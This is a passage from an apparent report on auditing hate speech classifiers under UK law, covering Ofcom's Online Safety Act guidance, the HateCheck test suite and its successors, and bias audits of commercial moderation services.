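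The Supreme Court's ruling on the meaning of "sex" interpreted the Equality Act and does not directly settle the word's meaning in section 62 of the Online Safety Act, but this makes little difference when labelling which characteristic a piece of content targets. Ofcom sometimes uses "gender" to cover both sex and gender reassignment, so an auditor who copies its examples into a codebook will have to sort them into those two categories.

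Age is the most surprising of the three omissions, because the law is about children. A post that calls pensioners a waste of money or teenagers stupid does not target any characteristic listed in section 62. Abuse of one person because of their age may still count as bullying, which section 62 covers without reference to any characteristic. Section 62 also covers content that encourages serious violence, whoever the victim is. An audit built on the six characteristics could therefore record nothing about many ageist posts that a platform handled correctly.

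### What Ofcom counts as abuse or hate

Ofcom treats content as abusive if it insults, belittles, threatens or dehumanises someone because of a listed characteristic. Content incites hatred if it encourages, advocates or justifies animosity, hostility, rejection or violence against a group. For example, a message that calls a man a slur for Pakistanis is abusive, and a post urging pubs to turn Pakistanis away incites hatred.

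The statute does not clearly divide the two in this way. Section 62(2) refers to content that targets a characteristic, which seems to cover a post calling all Pakistanis stupid even though it names no individual. Ofcom would probably treat the post as incitement, since it accepts that hateful expressions can incite others without directly calling on them to hate anyone. The duty to protect children is the same in either case, so annotators can apply the target label "race" without deciding which applies. Recording separately whether a post attacks a person or a group is still useful, because a classifier may detect one kind of attack well and the other poorly.

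Ofcom's examples of abuse include slurs, demeaning comments about someone's disability, and a video game character "skin" that portrays a harmful stereotype. Its examples of incitement include posts that compare a group to non-humans, claim that one race is superior to another, or encourage the view that men should subjugate women.

Content can count even if the victim does not have the characteristic it targets. A homophobic slur against a straight boy still counts, so annotators do not need to know his sexual orientation. Content can also target several characteristics, so an annotator can label a post both "race" and "sex", and an auditor can report a separate false negative rate for posts with both labels.

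The guidance is less clear about intention. Ofcom tells providers to consider how likely content is to be experienced as abuse or to incite hatred, rather than what the user intended. Yet one of its examples is a comment that deliberately misgenders someone to humiliate, insult, offend or "out" them. Annotators reading a single comment can rarely tell deliberate misgendering from a mistake. A codebook could ask for visible signs of intent, such as an insult in the same comment or misgendering that continues after the person has objected, but it would miss some of the comments Ofcom's example covers.

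Another example, which Ofcom lists as incitement, is a post promoting the idea that being transgender is not a valid identity. Read alone, this could include a calm statement of the belief protected in *Forstater*. But Ofcom's definition supports a narrower reading, because the post must encourage or justify something like hostility or rejection, and Ofcom adds that many kinds of content will qualify only in limited circumstances. It is safer to give such a post a mention label for gender reassignment, and to add the target label only if it also attacks trans people. Platforms established in Britain also risk a claim under the Equality Act if they restrict an author because of a protected belief.

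### Exclusions as test cases

Ofcom also lists content that it does not consider abuse or hate, including history clips that challenge stereotypes, victims' accounts of their experiences, counter-speech, satire, journalism and political disagreement. Many of these posts contain the same words as abusive ones. The table applies the report's two kinds of text label to five situations based on Ofcom's examples.

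| Content | Abuse or hate? | Target label | Mention label |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A comment demeans a boy because he is deaf** | Yes | Disability | Disability |
| **A post compares Roma people to vermin** | Yes | Race | Race |
| **A woman describes in detail the racist abuse she received** | No | None | Race |
| **A gay singer uses a reclaimed slur in a music video** | No | None | Sexual orientation |
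| **A comment attacks a Muslim politician's tax policy** | No | None | None |

A classifier is most likely to get the third and fourth rows wrong, and an auditor needs mention labels to find those errors. The comment in the last row doesn't mention the politician's religion. If the classifier flagged the comment because her name or photograph was nearby, the auditor couldn't detect the pattern from either text label and would need a person label for her.

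Auditors should report these exclusions separately. In an invented example, a classifier wrongly flags 2 of 200 everyday posts that mention gay people, and 40 of 100 posts in which gay people describe abuse they have suffered. The combined false positive rate of 14% hides the difference between 1% for the everyday posts and 40% for the posts about abuse. Adding more everyday posts to the test set would lower the combined rate without any improvement in the classifier.

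It is unclear exactly what counts as counter-speech. Ofcom's example is a debate in which people answer harmful narratives with "credible and compelling" alternatives. A user who shares a racist cartoon with the single word "disgusting" objects to it but offers no alternative narrative. Ofcom tells providers to consider how and where content appears and whom it is directed at, and to watch for substitute words and symbols that users adopt to avoid moderation. An annotator who sees only the text should be able to answer "cannot tell", and the auditor should report how often that happens for each characteristic. Content from recognised news publishers is exempt from these duties.

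### The other lists a platform meets

Stricter duties apply when abuse is also a crime, and they protect adults as well as children. Ofcom tells providers to follow the duties on illegal content when they have reasonable grounds to infer that content is illegal. The criminal law has several lists of characteristics of its own. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 changed the law on hate crime, so the two columns on aggravated offences and sentencing show the position before that Act.

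| | Equality Act, services | Section 62 | Stirring up hatred, England and Wales | Aggravated offences before 2026 Act, England and Wales | Sentencing before 2026 Act, England and Wales | Stirring up hatred, Scotland |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Age** | From 18 | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| **Disability** | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| **Gender reassignment** | Yes | Yes | No | No | Transgender identity | Transgender identity |
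| **Marriage and civil partnership** | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| **Pregnancy and maternity** | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |
| **Race** | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Religion** | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Philosophical belief** | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |
| **Sex** | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | If ministers add it |
| **Sexual orientation** | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

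The stirring-up offences in England and Wales are in the Public Order Act 1986. For race, abusive or insulting material can be enough if it is likely to stir up hatred. For religion and sexual orientation, the material must be threatening and the person must intend to stir up hatred. Changing "Pakistanis" to "Muslims" may therefore turn an illegal post into a legal one. If a classifier for illegal content gives different answers when an auditor swaps the groups in a sentence, the difference is not necessarily an error.

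England and Wales have no specific offence of stirring up hatred against women, disabled people or trans people, though threats and harassment against them can still be illegal under general offences. Northern Ireland's law on stirring up hatred includes disability, and Scotland's Hate Crime and Public Order (Scotland) Act 2021 adds age and variations in sex characteristics (being intersex). Scottish ministers can also add sex by regulations.

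Aggravated offences are versions of crimes such as assault and harassment that carry higher maximum sentences because the offender showed, or acted from, hostility towards a racial or religious group. For other offences, judges must treat hostility as making the crime more serious, and that rule covered more characteristics. The government had promised to use the Crime and Policing Act 2026 to extend the aggravated offences to disability, sexual orientation and transgender identity. An auditor who labels illegal posts should check which provisions were in force on the day of each post, because a new offence does not apply to earlier posts.

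The offences of stirring up hatred only partly overlap with section 62, so a single "hate speech" column will mix posts that a platform must act against for everyone with posts that it only has to keep from some children. An auditor can avoid this by recording each post's target and legal category in separate fields. The target label will stay usable if Parliament changes the list in section 62. Ofcom was due to advise in October 2026 on whether the priority content categories should change.

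### The legal reference to bias

The Online Safety Act mentions bias in its rules on "proactive technology", such as software that scans posts for particular kinds of content before anyone complains. The term does not cover tools that only assess posts users have reported. Schedule 4 requires Ofcom to have regard to a technology's "accuracy, effectiveness and lack of bias" when deciding whether to recommend it in a code of practice. Ofcom may also refer to technical standards, or include principles in the code designed to make the technology as free of bias as possible. It cannot recommend using proactive technology to scan private communications.

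The duty falls on Ofcom, and only when it is considering a recommendation. A platform that chooses to run its own hate speech classifier has no duty under Schedule 4 to test it for bias. Ofcom must also consider bias when it has found that a provider broke the Act and is deciding whether to order the provider to use a proactive technology. It must then also consider the technology's effects on free expression and privacy, and whether a less intrusive measure would do.

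The Act does not define bias or connect it to the six characteristics. An auditor could reasonably measure the false negative rate for attacks on each group, the false positive rate for harmless posts that mention each group, or the false positive rate for posts written by members of each group. A classifier could detect attacks on Black and White people equally well but wrongly flag harmless posts in slang that some Black users write in. Only an audit with labels for authors' race would detect this. Ofcom is also subject to the public sector equality duty, so it has a reason to look at all three measures.

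### Ofcom's decisions of November 2026

The Act treats a provider that adopts the measures recommended in Ofcom's codes as having met the relevant duties. In a statement of strategic priorities, the UK government says the Act requires platforms to proactively identify and remove illegal content, including material that stirs up hatred. But the codes have so far recommended little use of software to do this. Ofcom's first code on illegal content, completed in December 2024, recommended proactive technology on user-to-user services only for child sexual abuse material, according to *Ofcom’s proactive technology measures* (Smith, 2025), a critique by a lawyer who writes about internet regulation.

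Ofcom proposed in June 2025 that certain large platforms should look for suitable technology to detect further harms and adopt it where appropriate. The proposal covered fraud, grooming, child sexual abuse material and the encouragement of suicide, but not hate.

Ofcom announced its final decisions on 16 November 2026 in an update to its consultation page, *Online Safety* (2025). The decisions on automated detection are narrower than the proposal. For content not previously identified, Ofcom recommends proactive technology only for images of child sexual abuse. It also recommends hash matching, which compares uploads with a database of known material, for child sexual abuse and terrorism. Its published list of main decisions includes neither automated detection of hate speech nor a test for bias between groups. In spring 2027 Ofcom will consult on using proactive technology against a broader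 range of harms, which it has not yet named.

None of these measures was in force in early December. Ministers laid them before Parliament on the day of the announcement. Murray (2026), the responsible minister, told Parliament in *Updates to Ofcom's Online Safety Codes of Practice* that Ofcom may issue the codes unless either House objects within 40 days, and that the measures will take effect 21 days later. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Updates to the Illegal Content and Protection of Children Codes of Practice* (2026) lists amendments to four existing codes and a new code on detecting unknown content. The new code would be the natural place for any later recommendation on hate.

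There is a good argument for leaving hate out for now. Smith objects that software has only the post and perhaps some other platform data to work with, while the facts that make a post criminal are often not in that data. Tuning a tool to catch more illegal posts also usually makes it flag more lawful ones. Both problems are acute for hate, where a reclaimed slur and a hostile one can look the same, and where two of the three stirring-up offences depend on intention. His argument is weaker against software that sends doubtful posts to human reviewers and leaves them visible in the meantime.

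In its consultation response, Glitch, a charity concerned with online abuse of Black women, asked for mandatory independent audits of accuracy and bias, with published findings, and for standards on race and gender impact. These measures would fill the gap in Schedule 4, under which Ofcom can consider a technology's average performance without learning how one platform's version treats its own users. However, Glitch's request concerned the technology in Ofcom's proposals, so it would have to be extended to cover hate classifiers that platforms run by choice.

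Two of the November measures will affect hate content even without a recommended classifier. Platforms will have to keep suspected illegal content out of children's recommender feeds while they assess it. A harmless post about antisemitism could lose part of its audience during the assessment, and an audit of final decisions alone would miss that loss. Ofcom also recommends sanctions for users who share illegal content, and Murray adds that platforms should have policies on sanctions for content harmful to children. A wrong label on a post could therefore contribute to restrictions on its author's account. The Equality Act's questions about how a service treats its users then become relevant, and an audit cannot answer them from target labels.

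For illegal hate, Ofcom has so far put more weight on how quickly platforms respond to reports. In commitments Ofcom (2026) accepted on 15 May, the social network X promised to review reports of suspected illegal hate and terrorist content from UK users within 24 hours on average, measured over three months, and at least 85% of them within a fixed maximum time. X has since submitted its first quarterly report, according to Ofcom's *Monitoring X’s response to hate and terror content, and Grok investigation latest* (2026).

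Such an average can hide a difference between groups. Suppose X received 1,000 reports, of which 900 concerned attacks on large ethnic groups and took 20 hours each to review, while 100 concerned attacks on Irish Travellers and took 50 hours each. The average would be 23 hours, within the target, and nine in ten reviews would be finished in less than a day. Labelling each report with the group attacked would be enough to reveal the delay.

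## HateCheck: a hate speech test that cites the Act

Ofcom's November decisions let each platform choose its own hate speech classifier and how to test it. *HateCheck* is a public test set that takes its list of groups partly from the *Equality Act 2010*. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) wrote its 3,728 short English texts, labelled each one hateful or non-hateful, and used them to test four classifiers. Those classifiers are now out of date, but researchers were still testing new models on the same texts in autumn 2026.

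### How the researchers wrote the cases

At the time, researchers usually tested a classifier on posts held back from the dataset used to train it. A classifier could score well by learning the dataset's quirks. HateCheck instead uses a method from software engineering, with a separate test for each function a classifier should be able to perform.

To choose the functions, the team reviewed earlier research and interviewed 21 people who worked on online hate at 16 British, German and American NGOs. They listed 59 functions and kept 29, leaving out those that depended on images or the surrounding conversation and those, such as jokes, where people disagreed about what is hateful.

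Eighteen of the functions cover kinds of hate, including threats, slurs, hate phrased as a question and insults disguised by misspelling. The other 11 cover harmless text that resembles hate, such as slurs that a group has reclaimed and counter-speech that quotes an insult to condemn it. Interviewees raised problems with this kind of counter-speech most often.

Most cases come from templates such as "I hate...", which the team completed with each of seven groups in turn: women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. Ten trained annotators then checked the results, five to each case. At least four of the five agreed with the intended label for 99.4% of cases. The team removed the 22 cases that fell short, along with every case from the same templates to keep the groups balanced. That left 2,563 hateful cases and 1,165 harmless ones. Agreement was high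 partly because the team had already excluded the kinds of text that people argue about, so a high score shows that a classifier can handle clear cases.

Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for HateCheck* describes the group label as the group "targeted or referenced" by a case. The label is therefore a target label in hateful cases and a mention label in harmless ones. An auditor who separates the two can calculate each group's false negative and false positive rates. There are no person labels because the cases have no real authors.

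### What the first classifiers got wrong

Two of the four classifiers were versions of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. The team trained one on about 25,000 labelled tweets and the other on about 100,000. The remaining two were commercial products, Perspective from Google's Jigsaw unit and SiftNinja from Two Hat. The table shows error rates calculated from the published accuracy figures.

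| | BERT, smaller dataset | BERT, larger dataset | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **All hateful cases: missed** | 24.5% | 34.5% | 10.5% | 91.0% |
| **Direct threats: missed** | 12.8% | 24.1% | 0.0% | 95.5% |
| **Hateful slurs: missed** | 39.6% | 59.0% | 34.0% | 50.0% |
| **All harmless cases: flagged** | 64.0% | 51.5% | 51.8% | 13.4% |
| **Reclaimed slurs: flagged** | 60.5% | 66.7% | 71.6% | 81.5% |
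| **Counter-speech quoting hate: flagged** | 73.4% | 67.1% | 84.4% | 20.2% |
| **Negated hate ("No Muslim deserves to die"): flagged** | 87.2% | 88.0% | 96.2% | 3.8% |

Perspective missed the fewest attacks, but it flagged most of the messages that objected to one. It also flagged all 51 cases that contained a reclaimed form of the N-word or one of two reclaimed homophobic slurs, but only four of the 15 that contained a reclaimed "bitch". Röttger and colleagues concluded that the classifiers relied too heavily on particular words.

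To compare groups, HateCheck used the same 421 sentences for each, changing only the group's name. The BERT model trained on the smaller dataset classified 34.9% of the sentences about women correctly, compared with between 69.1% and 73.9% for every other group. The other BERT model did worst on disabled people (37.1%) and women (52.3%). Perspective scored about 80% for all seven groups, and SiftNinja scored between 23.0% and 27.6%.

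These are accuracy figures, so they do not show which kind of error affected women. They can also make a useless classifier look fair. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (Wang and Song, 2026) reports that 96 of the 421 sentences are harmless. A classifier that never flagged anything would therefore score 22.8% for every group, almost exactly SiftNinja's result for women and disabled people.

### The definition and the Act

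HateCheck defines hate speech as abuse aimed at a protected group, or at people because they belong to one. It defines protected groups by age, disability, gender identity, familial status, pregnancy, race, national or ethnic origins, religion, sex and sexual orientation. Röttger and colleagues write that this list "broadly reflects international legal consensus", citing the Equality Act, the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights.

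Two years later, *Multilingual HateCheck* (Röttger, Seelawi and colleagues, 2022) extended the test to ten more languages, dropped pregnancy and familial status from the definition, and changed "international" consensus to "Western" consensus. The table compares both definitions with the Act and gives the number of English cases for each group.

| Equality Act | HateCheck's definition | Multilingual definition | Groups in the English cases |
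|---|---|---|---|
| **Age** | Age | Age | None |
| **Disability** | Disability | Disability | Disabled people (484) |
| **Gender reassignment** | Gender identity | Gender identity | Trans people (463) |
| **Marriage and civil partnership** | Not listed | Not listed | None |
| **Pregnancy and maternity** | Pregnancy | Not listed | None |
| **Race** | Race, national or ethnic origins | Race, national or ethnic origins | Black people (482), immigrants (463) |
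| **Religion or belief** | Religion | Religion | Muslims (484) |
| **Sex** | Sex | Sex | Women (509) |
| **Sexual orientation** | Sexual orientation | Sexual orientation | Gay people (551) |
| **Not a characteristic** | Familial status | Not listed | None |

The other 292 cases name no protected group. Some differences in wording don't affect the scores. "Gender identity" is wider than gender reassignment, but HateCheck tests only trans people under it. "Familial status", which in American housing law means having children in the household, has no test cases.

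The omission of belief matters slightly more. One function checks that classifiers do not treat abuse of unprotected groups as hate speech, and its examples include "Death to all capitalists." A belief in capitalism might meet the *Grainger* test for philosophical belief, although "capitalist" can also mean someone who merely owns capital. The annotators may have had a fuller list than the published one. *To Jev or Not?* (Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos, 2026) paraphrases HateCheck's annotation guidelines and includes all nine of the Act's characteristics.

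HateCheck has no test cases for age, marriage or pregnancy, the same three characteristics that section 62 of the Online Safety Act leaves out. It covers at least one group for each of the six that section 62 includes, so it fits that later statute better than the Equality Act, which it cites.

HateCheck covers only some of the groups within each characteristic. Muslims are the only religious group in the English cases, so a good result doesn't show how well a model detects abuse of Jewish people, Sikhs or Hindus. There are also no cases about Irish Travellers. An auditor should therefore report these results under the name of the group tested, for example "Muslims: 2% missed" rather than "Religion: 2% missed".

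The immigrant cases are the hardest to classify under the Act. HateCheck lists them under national origin, but its appendix on slurs calls the category immigration status. The online lexicon that supplied the other slurs had no such category, so the team chose two slurs itself, one that the European far right uses for refugees and one for Mexican immigrants to the United States. The slur for Mexicans concerns national origins, which the Act includes under race. The slur for refugees is closer to immigration status, which the Supreme Court distinguished from nationality in *Taiwo*. If an auditor merged the immigrant cases with those about Black people, almost half of the "race" result would depend on a group whose legal classification is doubtful.

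### Should a test treat all groups alike?

HateCheck's definition covers White people under race and men under sex, as most of the Act does. However, its test cases target only seven groups, all of which often face discrimination, so they cannot show whether a classifier would catch a threat against men.

Farrell and Kouadri Mostéfaoui (2023), in *False Hopes in Automated Abuse Detection*, argue that symmetry is a mistake. They think laws such as the Equality Act should name the groups that people target instead of protecting broad grounds like gender and ethnicity, and that hate speech detection has copied the error. Groups that rarely suffer discrimination can claim the same protection as those that often do, while asylum seekers and sex workers get no specific protection. Tools that look for racism and sexism separately can miss abuse that targets a combination of characteristics, such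 as the stereotype of the "angry Black woman". One of HateCheck's interviewees, a Black woman, made a similar point about the abuse she received, and Röttger and colleagues accepted that the test lacked such cases.

The gaps concerning asylum seekers and Black women come from the list of labels, and a test can fill them with extra cases. More labels cannot settle the separate question of whether abuse of men or White people should count as hate speech.

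The main argument for a symmetrical rule is that it is easier to apply consistently. Annotators need only decide whether a text attacks people for their religion, not which religions are marginalised, which varies by country. Farrell and Kouadri Mostéfaoui concede that the broad approach may have made equality laws more pragmatic and easier to accept. Röttger (2023), in *Improving the Evaluation and Effectiveness of Hate Speech Detection Models*, gives the consistency argument some indirect support. He distinguishes datasets that record annotators' own opinions from those whose annotators all follow the same rules, and argues that shared rules allow a model to apply one belief consistently.

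But a shared rule can treat dominant and marginalised groups differently. According to Paschalides and colleagues, the guidelines for one widely used dataset exclude attacks on people for being male, White or heterosexual. Annotators can follow that instruction fairly easily, but deciding who else is marginalised is harder. *Improving Adversarial Data Collection by Supporting Annotators* (2024) counts only marginalised groups as targets and includes poor people, whom the Equality Act does not protect as such. *Hate Speech Criteria* (2022) describes a compromise in which attacks on dominant groups count only under stricter conditions, for example if they call for violence.

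There is little evidence that a symmetrical rule makes classifiers less accurate. *How Hate Speech Varies by Target Identity* (2022) removed attacks on dominant groups from existing datasets and found that this did not consistently improve classification. The experiment did not measure harm, which is Farrell and Kouadri Mostéfaoui's main concern.

The symmetrical rule is better for an audit against British law. Section 62 lists race and sex, so abuse of a boy for being White or male counts. An auditor who also records the specific group can still report attacks on Black people and White people separately, and give more weight to the more harmful errors.

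A test can also break its own rule by accident. *GPT-HateCheck* (Jin, Wanner and Shvets, 2024) used GPT-3.5 to write new cases for HateCheck's functions. One of its examples of non-hateful abuse against supposedly unprotected groups is a call to eradicate all heterosexuals. The correct label is "hateful", because HateCheck's definition includes sexual orientation.

### Successors

The multilingual version contains 36,582 cases in ten languages, including Arabic, Hindi, Mandarin, Polish and Spanish. Native speakers adapted the English sentences, and the team chose seven groups for each language to suit its culture. The Hindi cases include lower-caste people, whom the Equality Act protects only where caste is related to ethnic origins, and the German cases include Jewish people. The team left out reclaimed slurs because most of the languages had no direct equivalent.

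It then tested a classifier trained on Spanish, Italian and Portuguese posts. The classifier had done well on posts held back from training, but it correctly classified only 10.3% of the Arabic counter-speech that quoted hate and about 40% of the Spanish.

*GPT-HateCheck* tries to fix a weakness of templates, which use the same sentence for every group even though people abuse different groups in different ways. Abuse of immigrants often concerns crime, for instance, and abuse of trans people often concerns sexuality. GPT-3.5 generated 5,874 cases, of which 4,731 remained after a second model filtered them. They cover the same seven groups as the original HateCheck, so age and pregnancy are still missing.

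*SEAHateCheck* (Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues, March 2026) adapts HateCheck for Southeast Asia, with 13,579 checked cases in Indonesian, Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese. It keeps HateCheck's definition of hate speech, but local experts chose the protected categories, using each country's legislation as a guide. Age is on the lists for Singapore, Thailand and Vietnam but not for Indonesia, Malaysia or the Philippines. The Philippine and Vietnamese lists include people living with HIV. An equivalent British test would need cases on age, pregnancy, marriage and belief to match the Equality Act.

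### How current models score

Models have improved quickly on the original English cases. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) reported that three open models misjudged most counter-speech that quoted hate, with average error rates of 94% for Llama 3, 85% for Flan-T5 and 77% for Mistral. In September 2026, Wang and Song ran the test on four newer models from Chinese companies, and one of them, MiniMax M3.1 Flash, misjudged 27 of the same 173 cases (16%).

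Overall, the four models had a balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on hateful and harmless cases) between 95.3% and 96.6%. Paschalides and colleagues used macro-F1, a score out of 1 that penalises both missed attacks and false alarms. GPT-6 Sol scored 0.976 and GPT-5.6 Luna 0.974. The cases have been public for years, and Paschalides and colleagues caution that models may have seen them in training.

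Models with high average scores can still miss more hate speech against women than against other groups. Wang and Song compared each group's false negative rate with the average for the other six groups on identical sentences. The rate for women was 8.3 percentage points higher with Hy4 Preview, 4.4 points higher with DeepSeek Flash and 1.6 points higher with GLM-5.3-Flash. MiniMax had no clear gap.

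The models also had to explain their answers. Hy4 described "I have so much disdain for these women" as strong personal dislike, but called the same sentence about trans people hate speech. Its explanations showed this kind of contrast for 22 of the 30 sentences that it missed when they were about women but caught when they were about other groups. The difference in error rates is stronger evidence than these explanations, because a model's explanation may not reflect how it reached its answer.

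Wang and Song then added HateCheck's definition to the instructions. The definition lists sex, but the gap for women did not close. The definition does not list immigration status, and Hy4 stopped flagging 13 attacks on immigrants on the ground that the definition did not mention immigrants. HateCheck counts these answers as errors, although they fit the wording of the definition better than HateCheck's own labels do. A team that pastes the Equality Act's nine characteristics into a model's instructions could get the same result.

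Definitions do not reliably help with other groups either. Paschalides and colleagues tested seven other models on four datasets, giving them each dataset's own definition. Agreement with the dataset's labels rose significantly in eight of the 28 comparisons and fell significantly in eight others.

GLM's false positive rate was 10.4% on the harmless cases about Black people and no more than 3.6% on those about any other group. But eight of the 13 false positives about Black people involved reclaimed slurs, which HateCheck includes only for Black people, gay people and women. On the sentences that all seven groups share, the gap shrank to 3.6 points. Flagging reclaimed slurs is still an error, and *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) reports that the moderation model WildGuard flagged every reclaimed use of the three slurs tested.

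Scores are much lower on real posts. GPT-6 Sol's macro-F1 fell to 0.776 on posts from Twitter and Gab, a lightly moderated social network, and to 0.682 on comments from YouTube, Reddit and Twitter. Some of the drop may come from the datasets' labels, which follow different definitions and are less clear-cut than HateCheck's. GPT-5.6 Luna found 94% of the hateful posts in the Twitter and Gab set, but only 49% of the posts it flagged were labelled hateful. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) found the same trade-off between catching hateful posts and avoiding false alarms with GPT-5.1 on tweets in several languages. Most of the false alarms in that study were offensive tweets that did not attack a protected group. HateCheck has fewer than 200 cases of this kind, all short and unambiguous.

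## Audits of commercial moderation services

Instead of building a classifier, many websites send each comment to a service run by a company such as Amazon, Google or OpenAI, which returns scores for hate, insults and similar categories. The website chooses the scores at which it hides a comment or passes it to a human moderator. Researchers cannot look inside these services, but they can submit text and record the scores, as any customer can. Röttger and colleagues tested two of them with HateCheck's short, invented sentences. Later audits used far more text, including comments by real users.

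### Four cloud services in 2024

In *Watching the Watchers* (2024), Hartmann, Oueslati and Staufer tested the moderation services of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI on four datasets. Jigsaw, also called Civil Comments, contains reader comments from news sites, and HateXplain contains short posts by real people. ToxiGen and MegaSpeech include text written by AI. ToxiGen focuses on implicit hate, which demeans a group without slurs or open threats.

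The team sorted the posts by the group they concerned: women, LGBTQ+ people, people of colour, Muslims, and Asian, Jewish and Latinx people. MegaSpeech had no group labels, so the team trained a model to predict them. The model was right only 78% of the time, which makes any comparison between groups on that dataset less reliable.

All four services struggled with implicit hate. On ToxiGen, Amazon missed 52% of the hateful sentences and Microsoft missed 64%. On Jigsaw, Google wrongly flagged 58% of the harmless comments. All the services tended to flag too much speech about people of colour and LGBTQ+ people, and most did not reliably detect hate against disabled, Asian and Latinx people. Bias concerning women seemed to have been mostly corrected.

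### Five services in 2025

Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues published the follow-up, *Lost in Moderation*, at CHI 2025, a conference on human-computer interaction. They added Google's Perspective and replaced MegaSpeech with the Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC), a collection of real posts that contain stereotypes and implicit hate. They sent the five services more than five million queries between March and August 2024. Each cell below gives the false positive rate, then the false negative rate.

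| | Civil Comments | HateXplain | ToxiGen | SBIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Amazon** | 7.5% / 8.1% | 44.2% / 20.0% | 7.2% / 51.9% | 12.9% / 25.1% |
| **Google** | 58.4% / 1.8% | 76.8% / 4.0% | 39.1% / 35.5% | 50.3% / 22.4% |
| **Microsoft** | 20.4% / 28.1% | 61.2% / 10.3% | 16.4% / 63.9% | 32.0% / 42.0% |
| **OpenAI** | 17.1% / 25.6% | 41.1% / 8.9% | 5.6% / 33.2% | 9.0% / 53.4% |
| **Perspective** | 3.3% / 20.9% | 42.3% / 20.6% | 1.2% / 75.4% | 21.8% / 55.0% |

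The OpenAI error rates for ToxiGen cannot be right as printed. Half of the sentences are hateful, so these rates would give an accuracy of 80.6%, but the published accuracy is 70.3%. The 2024 audit's rates for the same test, 33.2% and 56.0%, do not give 70.3% either. Rates of 3.3% and 56.0% would, which suggests a misplaced decimal point in the first paper and another error in the second.

The Civil Comments figures for the four original services are the same in both papers, so the second audit does not independently confirm the first. Civil Comments may also make some services look better than they are. Jigsaw, the Google unit behind Perspective, published the dataset, and Perspective did much better on it than on the other three datasets.

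The errors also depend on the threshold. Perspective missed three quarters of the hateful ToxiGen sentences, yet it usually gave them higher scores than the harmless ones. A website that set a lower threshold would catch more of the hateful sentences but also flag more harmless ones.

Hartmann and colleagues compared groups using AUC, which doesn't require choosing a threshold. AUC is the chance that a service scores a randomly chosen hateful post higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 50% is no better than guessing. For each group, they mixed posts about that group with an equal number from the whole dataset. The results for ToxiGen follow.

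| | Amazon | Google | Microsoft | OpenAI | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Asian** | 80% | 75% | 65% | 86% | 85% |
| **Black** | 68% | 66% | 66% | 87% | 75% |
| **Disability** | 80% | 41% | 68% | 93% | 82% |
| **Female** | 86% | 76% | 71% | 82% | 90% |
| **Jewish** | 77% | 49% | 64% | 86% | 81% |
| **Latinx** | 71% | 73% | 57% | 86% | 72% |
| **LGBTQIA+** | 69% | 57% | 49% | 86% | 73% |
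| **Muslim** | 75% | 50% | 61% | 85% | 86% |

AUC does not show which kind of error a service makes. Hartmann and colleagues report that the services flagged too much harmless speech about Black and LGBTQIA+ people, and that most of them missed a lot of hate against disabled people. Microsoft's service was especially prone to miss hate against Asian and Latinx people. The most extreme case was Google's service, which flagged 385 of ToxiGen's 400 sentences about Jewish people, although half of the 400 are harmless. Google returns scores for 16 categories, some of which are topics such as "Health" and "Religion & belief", so the result could depend on which categories an auditor counts. The 2024 team tried several combinations and got similar results, but could not entirely rule out its own mistake.

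Hartmann and colleagues then estimated how much each word contributed to the wrong answers. Words such as "gay" and "jews" made harmless sentences more likely to be flagged, while cheerful words such as "lucky" made hateful ones less likely to be flagged. Two of the researchers read a sample of 928 false positives and 1,086 false negatives. Neutral mentions of a group accounted for 15% to 27% of the false positives from four of the services, but 6% of Perspective's.

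They disagreed with some of the dataset labels, judging that 13% of Perspective's supposed false positives and 10% of OpenAI's were hate speech. They were unsure about many others. The error rates in the first table therefore include some mistakes by the people or models that labelled the data.

Five million queries are too many for most auditors to repeat whenever a service changes. *Audit Me If You Can* (Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that chooses the most informative texts to send. On a hate speech model that the team had deliberately made biased, the method needed 144 queries to estimate the gap between two groups' AUCs to within 0.02, compared with 5,956 for ordinary sampling. On a commercial model that sorted biographies by profession, where the gap was smaller, it needed 340 instead of 1,748.

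### Swapping the group named in a sentence

A classifier's error rates may differ between groups because of the posts in the dataset rather than the classifier itself. If the posts about Muslims are harder to judge than those about Christians, even an unbiased classifier will make more mistakes on them. An auditor can avoid this problem by scoring a sentence, changing only the group it names, and scoring it again. Any difference in score must then come from the identity term.

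In an example from Hartmann and colleagues, "Being Muslim is fun" scored an average of 0.42 across the services and "Being Christian is fun" scored 0.36. A website with a threshold of 0.5 would leave both sentences up, but one with a threshold of 0.4 would flag only the first.

They repeated this with 34 pairs of terms, in 25,738 pairs of template sentences and 9,190 pairs based on HateXplain. Terms for most minority groups raised the score. The effect was strongest for LGBTQIA+ people, for whom it appeared in every service and sample. The word "gay" alone raised scores by an average of 0.24. Terms for Latinx people usually scored lower than "white". Amazon gave higher scores to harmless sentences about Muslims and Jewish people, but the difference disappeared in hateful sentences, probably because those sentences already scored close to the maximum. There were too few sentences about disability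 to draw a conclusion.

Changing the group named in a sentence can also change the final decision. Wang and Song ran HateCheck's shared sentences through four language models. With Hy4 Preview, changing the group altered the verdict for at least one group in 10.5% of the hateful templates, compared with 0.9% for MiniMax.

Swapping one group for another works as a test only if the new sentence still makes sense. *Towards Fairness Assessment of Dutch Hate Speech Detection* (Bauer, Kaushal and colleagues, 2025) gives "All Moroccans are troublemakers" and "All Dutch are troublemakers" as a good swap, but one of its automatic methods changed an instruction to speak Dutch into one to speak "Latina". In a real post from HateXplain, the writer accuses the Muslim world of exploiting Christians. After the swap, the Christian world is exploiting Christians, and a lower score for that sentence would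 be weak evidence of bias.

Hartmann and colleagues swapped "trans" with "straight", although a trans woman may be straight. Under the Equality Act, the comparison for gender reassignment is with someone who is not trans. They also swapped "arabic" with "christian", which replaces a language or ethnic group with a religion. If a service scored the two terms in either pair differently, an auditor could not tell which characteristic was responsible.

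### Language models as moderators
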